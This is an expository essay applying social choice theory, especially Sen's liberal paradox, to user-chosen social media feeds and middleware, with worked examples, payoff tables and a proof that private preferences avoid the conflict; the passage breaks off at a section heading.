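# User-Chosen Feeds, Their Effects on Others, and Sen's Liberal Paradox

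## User-chosen feeds and the basic terms of collective choice

A user-chosen feed is a social media feed in which the reader picks the filter or ranking algorithm. On most large platforms, the company decides which posts a feed contains and in what order, and people who dislike the result mostly have to press the company to change it for everybody. User-chosen feeds seem to make this unnecessary, because someone who wants less politics can filter it out without affecting the feed of someone who wants more, and neither has to persuade the other.

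When people each pick their own feed, what they all see, taken together, is still an outcome for the whole group. Social choice theory, which List (2013) describes in *Social choice theory* as the study of collective decision procedures, provides the vocabulary for asking whether anyone has made a decision for the group. The field also gives a reason for caution, because the economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that even minimal individual rights can conflict with what everybody prefers. How far that result applies to feeds depends on what users can actually set and what they care about.

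### What users can now control

Bluesky is a social network built on an open protocol, so outside developers can publish ranking algorithms for any user to choose. Thousands of these custom feeds exist. In AT Protocol's *MySky* (September 2026), Jonathan Stray describes one that readers can adjust stage by stage. MySky first gathers posts from accounts the reader follows, posts those accounts liked, posts by authors or on subjects the reader has shown an interest in, and posts that are popular across the network. It then scores each post for engagement (how likely the reader is to like, share or comment on it) and for constructiveness (whether it contains reasoned argument or shows respect, for example). Finally, it reorders the feed so that no single author or topic dominates. The two scores carry equal weight by default. Readers can lower the weight on constructiveness to get something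 close to a conventional engagement-ranked feed, or lower the weight on engagement to rank posts mainly by how constructive they are.

Instagram, which Meta owns, gives users much less control. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) and its later updates, the "Your Algorithm" panel began with short videos in December 2025 and reached the main feed in June 2026. The panel shows an AI-generated summary of the topics behind a user's recommendations, and the user can ask for more or less of a topic or type in a new one. Users cannot ask for more posts from accounts they already follow, as Bell noted in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (2026). Teenagers in the United States, but not adults, can now opt out of Instagram's algorithm under a settlement between Meta and state attorneys general, Bell reported in *US teens, and only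 teens, can now opt out* (2026). Everyone else who uses the panel can name topics, but Instagram still ranks the posts, so the feed is at most half user-chosen.

MySky is an example of middleware, meaning third-party software that filters or ranks a platform's content on a user's behalf. *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024) describes a market in which users can combine services from several providers, such as fact-checking from one and news ranking from another. *A Taxonomy of Middleware* (Brickman, 2025) uses the word more broadly to include analytics tools that show people how their own posts are doing, which have little to do with choosing a feed.

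Users also have older, blunter controls. Meta's *User Control* lists many, including a word filter (a vegetarian can hide suggested posts that mention steak), a mute that hides an account's posts without unfollowing it, and a block that stops another person from viewing the user's content or sending them messages. On Bluesky, people can also block through shared blocklists, so one person's judgement about whom to avoid takes effect for everyone who adopts the list. Bluesky makes both individual blocks and blocklists public by design, which allowed Sokoto, Badhuf and colleagues (2026) to map them in *Open or Blocked Skies?*.

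### Social states, rules and rights

A social state is a full description of the outcome for everyone. For feeds, it is a list of what each user sees. Subramanian (1993), in *Liberty, equality and impossibility*, writes the general form as x = (x₁, …, xₙ), where each entry describes one person's condition.

If two users, Ana and Ben, each choose between a newest-first feed (N) and one ranked by engagement (E), there are four possible social states: (N, N), (N, E), (E, N) and (E, E), with Ana's feed written first. With ten users and five feeds, there are 5¹⁰ states, nearly ten million. The theory depends on how people rank these states rather than individual feeds. Besides knowing that Ana likes newest-first for herself, one has to know how she ranks (N, N) against (N, E), where her own feed is the same and only Ben's differs.

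An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns many people's preferences or votes into one collective outcome or ranking. Tournesol, a research project that Zuckerman and Brickman (2025) describe in *Improving Social Media with Middleware*, is a working example. Its users compare YouTube videos, Tournesol combines the comparisons into one community recommendation algorithm, and a browser extension shows the results to people while they use YouTube. Each person decides alone whether to install the extension, but the recommendations it shows depend on many people's judgements.

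Different rules can produce different outcomes from the same preferences. Suppose nine users must decide whether their shared default feed will be ranked by engagement, recency or constructiveness.

| Number of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Engagement | Constructive | Newest-first |
| 3 | Newest-first | Constructive | Engagement |
| 2 | Constructive | Newest-first | Engagement |

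If the feed with the most first choices wins, the engagement feed wins with four. The Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second, so the constructive feed wins with 11 points against 8 for each of the others, even though nobody's opinion has changed. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* concludes that choosing a method of aggregation is itself a value judgement. In this example, whoever picked the voting rule in effect picked the feed.

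A platform that lets each user fill in their own entry also ends up with exactly one list. Advocates of middleware and theorists of social choice tend to disagree about whether "everyone picks their own" is therefore one more aggregation rule or a way of doing without one.

The case for letting each user fill in their own entry usually rests on the idea of a personal sphere, the matters that one person is entitled to settle alone. Sen says in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that if you prefer pink walls to white, then other things being equal society should let you have pink, even if most people would like to see your walls white. A word filter on one's own feed looks like the same sort of matter. A choice between two states can belong to Ana's personal sphere when they differ only in her entry, as (N, N) and (E, N) do. The choice between (N, N) and (N, E) can likewise belong to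 Ben's, but the choice between (N, E) and (E, N) belongs to neither, because both entries change. Subramanian builds a formal principle of liberty out of pairs like these, using the philosopher Allan Gibbard's idea that some features of a social state are personal to one individual. The lists show only whose entry changes, so it takes a further, moral claim to say that Ana is entitled to settle the matter.

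Under the Pareto condition, if everyone prefers one state to another, society must rank it higher. If Ana and Ben both prefer (N, N) to (E, E), a rule that ranks (E, E) higher violates the condition. The condition does not apply if they disagree, so it seems very weak, since somebody will disagree on most questions about a large platform. When everyone does agree, it applies whatever their reasons. Ana may prefer (N, N) because she wants the newest posts herself, while Ben may not mind which feed he has and prefer (N, N) because he thinks engagement ranking is bad for Ana.

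### Two things the word "externality" covers

An externality is an effect of one person's choice on someone who had no part in it. If Ana blocks Ben, her posts disappear from his feed without his having a say. In arguments about feeds, people also use the word when they are unhappy about what somebody else is reading, which is a different complaint. Hogg and colleagues weigh the negative externalities that middleware might create, and they list both harassment and entrenched echo chambers among the risks. Harassment is done to its victim, whereas a person who worries that strangers live in an echo chamber may see no change in their own feed.

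That worry is a nosy preference, meaning a preference about what happens to others, in this case what they see. A private preference depends only on one's own feed. The test is how Ana ranks (N, N) and (N, E). She sees the same thing in both, so if her preferences are private, she is indifferent between them. If she ranks one above the other, she has a nosy preference, whatever her motive. Sen used the word "nosey" for a majority that wants to dictate whether you sleep on your back or your belly, and there it sounds like a reproach. *Aggregation* uses the term without judging whether the preference is good, and also applies it to someone who does not want others to see instructions for building a bomb, or who wants to stop the disclosure of other people's personal data.

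Now suppose that Ana and Ben have only private preferences, so neither cares what the other reads. Ana's choices can still change what Ben sees because of how the software works. Bluesky (2023) encountered this as an engineering problem. An app can carry out a mute by itself, because a mute changes only the view of the person who set it. A block needs servers and apps across the network to cooperate, because it changes what two people can see and do. While logged in, neither account can read the other's posts. In terms of the list, a mute changes one entry and a block changes at least two.

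Other controls affect more people than a block does, because one user's choice changes what many others see in their feeds. Frazee's *New Anti-Toxicity Features on Bluesky* (2024) explains that the person who starts a thread on Bluesky can hide replies to it, which puts them behind an extra screen for every reader. The same person can detach their post from someone else's quotation of it. This may stop a pile-on, but Frazee concedes that people also use quotations to correct misinformation. X also lets people hide replies to their posts, and it does not notify the authors of those replies. AlternativeTo's *Bluesky adds Discover feed controls for follower-only posts* (2026) reports that since August 2026 Bluesky users have also been able to keep their posts out of non-followers' Discover feeds.

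Middleware can fall on either side of this line. Brickman separates tools that only rewrite what their user sees, typically browser extensions, from tools that send information to the platform's servers and may request different behavior from them. Zuckerman and Brickman think one person's middleware usually leaves other users unaffected. This is clearly true of the direct effect of a browser extension that reorders a page, but it is less clear for one of their own examples. Block Party, a 2018 add-on for Twitter, let a user block everyone who had liked an abusive tweet in one go. It served a good purpose, protecting its user, but it did so by changing the terms on which other people could use the site.

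Let *a* be Ana's settings and *b* be Ben's, and hold the pool of posts fixed. If nobody's settings affect anybody else's feed, the social state is (*f*(*a*), *g*(*b*)), where the first entry is Ana's feed and the second is Ben's. Once blocks are possible, it becomes (*f*(*a*, *b*), *g*(*a*, *b*)). Ben can then have a strong view about *a* without being nosy, since *a* helps to determine what he sees. Control over one's own settings is also no longer the same as control over one's own entry in the list. Ana can mute Ben and stay within her personal sphere as the pairs define it, but blocking him falls outside that sphere because it also affects his feed. That does not make the block wrong, but the example of the pink walls is not enough to defend it.

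The two complaints also call for different evidence and different remedies. Engineers can find out whether one user's settings alter another's feed, and can sometimes redesign the system to prevent it. But no redesign of Ben's filter will stop Ana from minding what he reads. Sen's theorem requires only that people mind such things, so the conflict he found can arise even when each user's settings change only that user's own feed.

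The line between private and nosy preferences is harder to draw in practice than in the notation, because a list of feeds leaves out everything that happens off the screen. Say Ben's feed is full of posts urging people to harass Ana, and she would like him not to see them. Her own feed is the same either way, so her preference is nosy by the test above, although she fears being harassed. Subramanian's entries describe a person's whole condition, and on that fuller list the harassment would appear in Ana's own entry and her preference would count as private. Some of the disagreement about nosy preferences is about how much of a person's life the list should record.

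## Sen's theorem, worked through with two users and one channel

In 1970 Sen proved that no aggregation rule that ranks the social states can satisfy three mild-looking conditions without sometimes producing a cycle, in which one state ranks above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. The conditions are these:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings. Each individual ranking must be complete and transitive (someone who puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C), but people may otherwise rank the states however they like.
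- The Pareto condition: society's ranking follows every unanimous preference.
- Minimal liberalism: at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of states, which means that their own ranking of the pair, whichever way it goes, becomes society's.

*The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) uses the field's shorthand for Sen's theorem, which is that minimal liberalism and the weak Pareto principle together violate acyclicity. "Weak" means that the principle applies only when everybody strictly prefers the same state.

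Minimal liberalism requires very little freedom. A platform with a billion users would satisfy it by letting two of them each decide one detail of their own feed, with everything else in the world held fixed. Sen also proved a version in which each person's power works in only one direction, so Ana could keep a channel out of her feed but could not insist on having it there. An impossibility theorem is stronger when its conditions are weaker, and almost any real system of rights gives people more freedom than these conditions require.

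A cycle leaves society without a best option, because for each of the three states, the same rule ranks another one higher. Sen required only that society's ranking always provide a best option, unlike the economist Kenneth Arrow, whose older and better-known theorem of 1951 showed that another set of reasonable conditions cannot all hold together. Arrow relied on two assumptions that Sen did without.

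One was full transitivity, which requires society's ranking to be transitive even across ties, so that if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. Requiring only that the ranking have no cycles is weaker. Suppose society ranks one state above another only when everybody prefers it, and otherwise calls the two a tie. This rule never produces a cycle, because the same cycle would have to appear in each person's own ranking. But its ties are not transitive, because a state can tie with two others even when everybody prefers one of those two to the other. Sen pointed out that Arrow's remaining conditions are compatible if society needs only a best option from every set, not a fully transitive ranking. Loosening transitivity therefore avoids Arrow's impossibility result but not Sen's. The unanimity rule fails minimal liberalism because if Ana wants a channel out of her feed and Ben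 wants it there, the rule declares a tie, even though Ana is entitled to decide.

Arrow also assumed the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which society's ranking of two states may depend only on how people rank those two. The Borda count violates this assumption because the points that two feeds earn also depend on where people place the third. Sen's theorem also applies to rules that violate independence, as *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) notes. Independence restricts how a rule's results for different combinations of rankings relate to each other, but the proof uses only one combination. In that combination, the rights and the Pareto condition together settle every pair the proof needs, and the rule may use any information to settle the rest.

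A better way of counting preferences will therefore not remove the conflict. Comparing how much different people gain or lose offers a way around Arrow's theorem, but Sen (1999) argued in his Nobel lecture that it does not satisfactorily resolve this conflict. Ana has a claim over her feed because it is hers, and that claim would be no weaker if Ben felt more strongly about the feed than she did. Unanimity does not depend on strength of feeling either.

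### Lady Chatterley's Lover

Sen's own example has two people, known in the literature as Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of D. H. Lawrence's novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. There are three social states: Prude reads the book, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

As Piggins and Salerno (2016), in *Sen cycles and externalities*, retell the story, Prude would most like nobody to read it. If somebody must, he would rather it were himself, because he believes the book could make Lewd even more depraved. Lewd would rather read the book than leave it unread, but he would like it best if Prude had to read it, since he would enjoy Prude's discomfort. The cycle takes three steps:

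1. "Prude reads" and "nobody reads" differ only in what Prude does, so he is decisive over the pair. He prefers that nobody read, and society must rank "nobody reads" above "Prude reads".
2. "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads" differ only in what Lewd does, so he is decisive over that pair. Society must rank "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads".
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads". By the Pareto condition, society must rank "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads".

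"Lewd reads" is now above "nobody reads", which is above "Prude reads", which is above "Lewd reads".

### The same cycle in two feeds

The argument doesn't depend on books or sex, so it can be restated with a partisan channel on a platform that Ana and Ben use. Ana dislikes the channel, but she would rather watch it herself than have Ben watch it, perhaps because she thinks it makes him angry. Ben likes the channel, but he would most like Ana to watch it, perhaps because he thinks it would change her mind. The example leaves out, for now, the case in which both of them watch it.

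Ana's ranking, from best to worst, is "neither sees it", "only Ana sees it", "only Ben sees it". Ben's is "only Ana sees it", "only Ben sees it", "neither sees it". The table shows which state each user prefers in each pair, except for the two preferences that a rule with these rights has to disregard.

| | "Neither" or "only Ana" | "Only Ana" or "only Ben" | "Only Ben" or "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
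| Ana prefers | Neither | Only Ana | (disregarded) |
| Ben prefers | (disregarded) | Only Ana | Only Ben |
| Society's ranking | Neither, by Ana's right | Only Ana, by the Pareto condition | Only Ben, by Ben's right |

Read from left to right, the bottom row puts "neither" above "only Ana", "only Ana" above "only Ben", and "only Ben" above "neither".

The two blanks help explain how two people with transitive preferences can end up with a cyclic collective ranking. Saari and Petron (2006), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, observe that once a rule disregards such opinions, the remaining information doesn't show whether people's preferences are transitive or cyclic. In the blank on her row, Ana prefers "neither". If she preferred "only Ben" there instead, her preferences would be cyclic, but society's ranking would stay the same because the rule never uses that entry.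 The same is true if Ben's blank is changed from "only Ana" to "neither". The rule therefore has to give Ana and Ben the same ranking it would give two people who both held the cycle, and those two would agree unanimously on a cyclic ranking.

This is a good diagnosis, but a rule that brings the missing entries back in has to limit somebody's right, because the point of giving Ben a right over his own feed is that Ana's opinion of it should not count. Saari and Petron propose such a limit, based on strong negative externalities.

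Sen considered dropping the ban on cycles in the social ranking and found that the difficulty comes back if the conditions are restated for choices. It therefore applies even to a feed system that ends up in one social state without ever ranking them. The restated Pareto condition excludes any state to which everyone prefers some other available state, and a decisive person's right excludes the state they like less in their pair. Ana's right then excludes "only Ana", Ben's right excludes "neither", and the Pareto condition excludes "only Ben", so no state is left for the system to end up in.

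### When both can watch

In Sen's example, at most one of Prude and Lewd can read the book, so their decisions are not independent, as *A Model for the Capability Approach* (Parikh, 2025) points out. Feeds are different, because a channel can appear in any number of them at once. This raises the question of whether the conflict comes from the shortage of copies, and would disappear if Ana and Ben could each decide without using up anything the other needs.

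We can check this by allowing all four combinations and assigning numbers to the preferences. Ana's payoff falls by 1 if she sees the channel and by 2 if Ben sees it. Ben's payoff rises by 1 if he sees it and by 2 if Ana sees it. If both see it, Ana's payoff is −1 − 2 = −3 and Ben's is 1 + 2 = 3. The table lists Ana's payoff first.

| | Ben skips the channel | Ben sees the channel |
|---|---|---|
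| Ana skips the channel | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| Ana sees the channel | −1, 2 | −3, 3 |

Now Ana and Ben each choose their own feed. If Ben skips the channel, Ana gets 0 by skipping it and −1 by seeing it. If he sees it, she gets −2 by skipping it and −3 by seeing it. She is better off skipping it either way. Ben gains 1 by seeing it whatever Ana does. Free choice therefore leads to "only Ben", with payoffs of −2 for Ana and 1 for Ben. Both would prefer "only Ana", with payoffs of −1 and 2.

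Including the fourth state adds a second cycle, so the shortage of copies did not cause the first. Ana is now also decisive between "only Ben" and "both", and Ben between "only Ana" and "both". Society must therefore rank "only Ben" above "both" and "both" above "only Ana". The unanimous preference for "only Ana" over "only Ben" completes this cycle, as it did the original one.

*Individual Liberalism in a Paretian Society* (Fine, 1975) linked Sen's example to the Prisoner's Dilemma, as Saari and Petron acknowledge. In that game, each of two suspects does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. In the feed version, cooperating would mean that Ana watches a channel she dislikes and Ben gives up one he likes. Each is better off refusing, but when both refuse, they get the outcome they both rank third out of four, when they could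 have had the one they both rank second. Saari and Petron show that every example of Sen's theorem has an associated game of this kind, and that any game meeting certain simple conditions yields an example of the theorem.

The reading is helpful because it shows what happens in practice. Ana and Ben set their filters, and the system settles at "only Ben" and stays there instead of cycling. A user-chosen feed respects both rights in full and violates the Pareto condition. A platform that put the Pareto condition first would have to show the channel to the user who filtered it out and hide it from the user who asked for it.

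In the usual prisoner's dilemma, a suspect who confesses adds years to the other's sentence, which is harm by anyone's standards. In the feed version, each person's choice leaves the other's feed unchanged, and the losses come entirely from nosy preferences. If neither person gained or lost anything from the other's viewing, "only Ben" would give Ana 0 and Ben 1, the best each can get.

Some nosiness is also harmless. Suppose seeing the channel lowers Ana's utility by *c* and Ben's seeing it lowers hers by *d*, while seeing it raises Ben's utility by *b* and Ana's seeing it raises his by *e*, with all four numbers positive. Free choice still leads to "only Ben", which gives Ana −*d* and Ben *b*. "Only Ana" would give them −*c* and *e*. Both prefer "only Ana" exactly when *d* is greater than *c* and *e* is greater than *b*, meaning each cares more about the other's feed than about their own.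 They never both prefer either of the other two states to "only Ben", because Ben prefers "only Ben" to "neither" and Ana prefers it to "both". If Ben's viewing lowered Ana's utility by only 0.5, and her own viewing lowered it by more, she would still be nosy but would prefer "only Ben" to "only Ana". She and Ben would then disagree about "only Ana", and the Pareto condition would not apply.

The theorem uses only the order in which people rank the states. These numbers just make it easier to see what each person would choose.

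### The general proof

The examples use particular pairs of states, but Sen's result holds for any pairs. Let Ana be decisive over *x* and *y*, and let Ben be decisive over *z* and *w*. Because the domain is unrestricted, no such rule can exist if even one combination of rankings forces a contradiction. The notation *x* > *y* means "*x* ranks above *y*".

If the two pairs are the same, Ana may prefer *x* to *y* while Ben prefers *y* to *x*. Society must then rank each state above the other, which is impossible.

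If the pairs overlap in one state, let that state be *x*, so that Ana is decisive over *x* and *y* and Ben over *z* and *x*. Give them these rankings:

- Ana: *x* > *y* > *z*
- Ben: *y* > *z* > *x*
- Everyone else: any ranking with *y* > *z*

Ana's right requires society to rank *x* > *y*. Everyone prefers *y* to *z*, so the Pareto condition requires *y* > *z*. Ben's right requires *z* > *x*. Together, these rankings form the cycle *x* > *y* > *z* > *x*. The three-state feed example is this case, with "neither" as *x*, "only Ana" as *y* and "only Ben" as *z*.

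If all four states are distinct, the cycle has four steps and uses the Pareto condition twice:

- Ana: *w* > *x* > *y* > *z*
- Ben: *y* > *z* > *w* > *x*
- Everyone else: any ranking with *w* > *x* and *y* > *z*

Ana's right gives *x* > *y*, the Pareto condition gives *y* > *z*, Ben's right gives *z* > *w*, and the Pareto condition gives *w* > *x*. That completes the proof, since no other arrangement of two pairs is possible.

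With two users and one channel, any pair of states that differs only in Ana's feed shares a state with any pair that differs only in Ben's. For their rights to cover separate states, something else must vary. Suppose there is a third user, Cal, who reports on the channel for a newspaper, and each state is named by who sees the channel. Ana is decisive between "nobody" and "only Ana", and Ben between "only Cal" and "Ben and Cal". From best to worst, Ana and Cal both rank the states "only Cal", "nobody", "only Ana", "Ben and Cal". Ben ranks them "only Ana", "Ben and Cal", "only Cal", "nobody". Society must put "nobody" above "only Ana" because Ana is decisive, "only Ana" above "Ben and Cal" because all three prefer it, "Ben and Cal" above "only Cal" because Ben is decisive, and "only Cal" above "nobody" because all three prefer it. These rankings form a cycle, even though the two rights have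 no state in common.

The proof never uses the fact that *x* and *y* differ only in Ana's feed. It would also work if Ana decided between two tax rates. Piggins and Salerno give the example of a university that lets each of two professors decide the ranking of the two job candidates with whom that professor has written papers. The university can run into the same cycle, although it gave the professors this power for their expertise and nobody's liberty is at stake. The personal sphere adds a reason to want people to be decisive. That reason is strong for wallpaper or a word filter and weak elsewhere. *Single-crossing dominance* remarks that if the alternatives were policies on state surveillance, minimal liberalism would make at least two individuals dictators over some part of the policy.

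### Which condition should give way

The proof needs only one troublesome combination of rankings, and most combinations cause no trouble. In the three-state feed example, Ana and Ben can each rank the states strictly in six ways, which makes 36 combinations. Only two of them produce a cycle: the one described above, and its mirror image, in which Ben dislikes the channel and Ana would most like him to watch it. Real preferences do not fall at random, so two in 36 is no estimate of how often people on a platform will find themselves in this position. But it does show that rights and unanimous preference are compatible in most cases, and Saari and Petron likewise observe that people make personal decisions every day without causing a problem for society. Sen proved that no rule can guarantee both in every case. (Gibbard later proved a stronger result, in which fuller rights can clash with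 each other without any help from the Pareto condition.)

The theorem also leaves open which condition to give up, and people who accept the proof disagree about this. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) surveys the disagreement. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that rights should always come first. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell give priority to the Pareto principle, and think that the possibility of leaving everyone worse off counts against any principle of fairness, including one of liberal rights.

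Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham, two of Sen's first critics, argued in 1971 that he had misdescribed liberalism, which has no general presumption in favour of free choice once one person's choice affects another's welfare. On that view, Ben would have no special claim to watch the channel, since Ana minds. Sen replied that this kind of liberalism protects people only when nobody objects to what they are doing, and so adds nothing to the Pareto principle. People need rights when others do object, whether to a book, a dress or an opinion. He called their version an "empty box" and agreed that his theorem had no bearing on it. His reply seems to show that a liberal needs a stronger condition than theirs, but not that this condition has to be power over a social ranking.

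Restricting the domain looks no easier, because platforms and governments can't stop people from having nosy preferences and can only hope that such preferences are rare. Sen suggested in 1970 that liberty may ultimately depend less on rules for social choice than on people coming to respect each other's personal choices. If they did, unrestricted domain would still fail in principle, but the combinations of preferences that cause the conflict would rarely occur.

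By 1976 Sen had decided that the Pareto condition was the one to relax. Chang quotes his conclusion that the conflict shows "the unacceptability of the Pareto principle as a universal rule". But Sen also granted that a community cannot lightly reject what all its members prefer. He wanted to waive the principle in some cases and keep it in the rest.

His reason was that it can matter why people prefer what they do. Chang recounts Sen's example of two states of affairs in which a poorer person gains at a richer person's expense. In one, the government has taxed the richer person to help the poorer. In the other, it has let the poorer person torture the richer, and the torturer enjoys it. Sen stipulates that each person is equally well off in both, so anyone who judges only by levels of welfare has to call them equally good. Sen thought this absurd. The Pareto principle is a mild form of the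 same approach, since it treats everything else as irrelevant when people's preferences agree.

The feed example supports Sen's argument well. Ana and Ben both prefer "only Ana" to "only Ben", but "only Ana" puts the channel in Ana's feed, though she dislikes it, and leaves it out of Ben's, though he likes it. Each gets the feed they like less for themselves, and they agree only because of what each wants for the other. Kaplow and Shavell would answer that Ana and Ben both still prefer "only Ana", all things considered, and would ask who benefits from denying it to them. Sen's argument doesn't settle that question, but it does show that unanimity can be a poor guide to what people want for themselves, and that an aggregation rule based only on rankings cannot identify the cases where it is.

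Sen took a more balanced position in his Nobel lecture, writing that the claims of liberty and unanimous preference must qualify each other. He added that the priority between them should take account of the trade-offs people themselves endorse, including their political values as well as their desires. Ana might wish that Ben would skip the channel but believe that the decision should be his. A ranking of social states would record only her wish, but in Sen's later view her belief affects how much that wish should count.

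## The view that choosing one's own feed leaves nothing to aggregate

Sen's conflict arises only if people mind what others read. Many advocates of user-chosen feeds write as though people mostly want control over their own reading. On this view, platforms face a problem of collective choice only because they impose one algorithm on everybody, and the problem goes away once each reader can pick their own. The advocates do not use the language of social choice theory, but their case is easy to restate in it and can then be proved under fairly strict assumptions.

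### The advocates' case

The idea reached a wide audience through a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. In 2020 the group proposed that competing companies take over the filtering of political content from Google, Facebook and Twitter. Fukuyama told a panel, transcribed by Hendrix in *Reconciling Social Media & Democracy* (2021), that the group started out studying antitrust law but decided that the platforms' political power was a bigger problem than the economic harm they did. He wanted a remedy that would work whoever owned the platforms, including a future owner with strong political aims. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) quotes him saying that big corporations have "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to decide which information to amplify. In a passage that Hogg and colleagues reproduce, the group wrote that middleware would move such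 decisions from "a single CEO" to "a variety of informed and diverse intermediaries".

Another argument starts from how much users differ. Facebook personalizes every feed, but Singh (2025) points out in *Reimagining Social Media Through Middleware* that it uses the same ranking algorithm and goals for everyone. Targeting by personal traits has harmed some groups, especially in housing, jobs and credit, while some LGBTQ+ teenagers say recommendations based on their sexuality helped them find a community. No single policy on using such data suits all of them. In an article for the online publication ProMarket, Singh adds that replacing engagement with a worthier goal would not solve this, because any single algorithm has to favour some contested values over others.

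The technologist Richard Reisman comes closest to saying that nothing is left to aggregate. A service has network effects if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people join. Posting has strong network effects, since speakers want to reach everyone who will listen. But Reisman (2021) writes in *The Internet Beyond Social Media Thought-Robber Barons* that filtering has "minimal network effects", so people can choose their filters independently. He would therefore split the large platforms by function, keeping one more or less universal pool of posts and opening the filtering to competition. Reisman recounts that the technology writer Mike Masnick made a more radical proposal in 2019, which was to have open protocols for every part of social media, as there are for email, so that anyone could write a filter that worked with everyone else's services. The same year, the computer scientist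 Stephen Wolfram suggested to a US Senate subcommittee that platforms could prepare the data on each post and leave the final ranking to outside providers.

Lawyers have a more practical reason to like the idea. *The Future of Platform Power* (Keller 2021) explains that under the First Amendment, Congress can't force platforms to take down many kinds of dangerous speech or to spread particular messages, and middleware requires neither. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court suggested that a platform's ranking of posts is protected expression. The Court did not address a law requiring user choice. *The Case for Mandating Finer-Grained Control Over Social Media Algorithms* (Diab 2024) argues that such a law would still be justifiable, because platforms could go on offering their own ranking alongside the others. Zuckerman and Brickman find support in section 230(b)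 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which makes it US policy to encourage technologies that "maximize user control" over what people receive.

Fukuyama's argument about power does not depend on whether filters affect other people. Even if they did, having fifty companies make them might be better than having three. The claim that nothing is left to aggregate is stronger and requires something like Reisman's claim that the choices are independent.

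### A proof under private preferences

Three assumptions are enough to prove it:

- Private preferences: each user cares only about their own feed.
- Free combination: any feed that one user could have is compatible with any feed that another could have.
- Separate control: each user's choice settles their own feed and changes nothing in anyone else's.

Let each user choose the feed they like best, and call the resulting social state *x*\* = (*x*₁\*, …, *x*ₙ\*). Free combination guarantees that this state is possible. It is also Pareto efficient, meaning that no other possible state is better for somebody and worse for nobody. To see why, suppose some other possible state *y* were better for Ana and worse for nobody.

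1. Ana prefers *y* to *x*\*.
2. Her preferences are private, so she must like her own feed in *y* better than her own feed in *x*\*.
3. By free combination and separate control, she could have had that feed whatever anyone else chose.
4. But she chose her favourite, so she cannot like another available feed better. No such *y* exists.

The result is stronger than efficiency. Usually there are many efficient states, each favouring different people, and a society has to choose among them. Here one state gives everybody their favourite. When the nine users in the earlier example had to agree on a default feed, the vote by first choices gave four of them their favourite, and the Borda count gave only two of them theirs. All nine get their favourite if each picks their own feed.

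Nobody gains by misreporting their preferences, either. Suppose users describe their preferences to a program that selects each person's feed. Ana's report affects only her own feed, so an honest report gets her the best feed available, whatever the others report. Users who vote on a shared feed can gain by misreporting. In the vote by first choices, the two users who favour the constructive feed could both vote for newest-first, which would then beat engagement by five votes to four and give them their second choice instead of their third.

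Sen's cycle cannot arise under these assumptions. If Ana's right puts one state above another, the two states differ only in her feed, so she prefers the higher one and everyone else is indifferent. If the Pareto condition puts one state above another, everybody prefers the higher one. In both cases somebody prefers the higher state and nobody prefers the lower. Because nobody prefers the lower state in any ranking, a cycle of these rankings could return to its starting state only if everyone were indifferent among all the states in it. But somebody prefers the higher state in each ranking, so the cycle is impossible.

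Sen's theorem still stands, because assuming private preferences means giving up unrestricted domain.

### What fails without each assumption

Without private preferences, step 2 fails. In the partisan channel example, Ana preferred "only Ana" to "only Ben", but not because she liked her own feed better in that outcome. Free choice was inefficient there, but it gave her no reason to misreport, because nothing she said about her own feed could change Ben's.

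Even honesty becomes hard to define if the feed Ana wants depends on the one Ben has. Suppose they like to discuss their feeds over lunch. Each gets a payoff of 2 if both use the constructive feed, 1 if both use the engagement feed, and 0 if their feeds differ. If both start on the engagement feed, neither gains by switching alone, though both would gain by switching together. Ana has no feed that is best regardless of which one Ben uses. These preferences count as nosy, although they aren't meddlesome.

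Free combination fails when some filters cannot stay in business. Suppose 100 users want new feeds, and each provider needs 50 subscribers to open. Local news is the favourite of 49 users, sport of another 49 and chess of the other 2, and everyone likes the platform's default least. If all of them sign up for their favourite, no provider opens and they all keep the default, though every one of them would prefer local news. The three favourites cannot all operate at once, so the state *x*\* in the proof is not available. A chess fan can now also gain by misreporting, because signing up for local news brings it to 50 subscribers and lets the fan escape the default.

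This has some basis in experience. In the early 2000s the Internet Content Rating Association planned to let people choose filters from outside curators, such as a blocklist from their church. Keller says the curators never appeared, because the work was hard and thankless and the scheme gave them no way to earn money. Filtering is still expensive. Hogg and colleagues estimate that X gets perhaps 500 million posts a day, far too many for a small company to process alone. Providers could share the basic work, and Keller suggests a common database that would explain slang or translate a song once for everybody. She also warns that such a database could spread the large platforms' judgements along with the facts, so that users would have many filters to choose from but all would rely on much the same assessments.

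Without separate control, step 3 fails, and this can happen even if nobody is nosy. Reisman himself notes that social media filters rank posts partly by how other people have responded to them. Suppose Ana and Ben can each filter out posts that nobody has rated yet. Reading and rating such posts makes the reader's own feed worse by 1 but improves the other's by 2. Each is better off filtering them out, whatever the other does. If both filter them out, each gets 0, but if both read and rate them, each gets −1 + 2 = 1. Ana cares only about her own feed, but she can't choose the better version of it herself because it depends on Ben's setting. Experiments and field data are needed to measure how large such effects are on real platforms.

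Reisman's claim about network effects does not rule this out. A filter can work well without many users and still change somebody else's feed, in which case users do not have separate control. Block Party, the add-on for blocking harassers in bulk, would have been useful to a single subscriber, yet that subscriber's blocks changed what other people could see. Reisman's claim is also open to doubt. In ProMarket, Singh predicts that network effects and economies of scale, especially in data, could concentrate the market for filters again. I expect this to matter less for a filter that sorts posts by date or hides certain words than for one that learns from its users' behaviour.

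### Settings and competition

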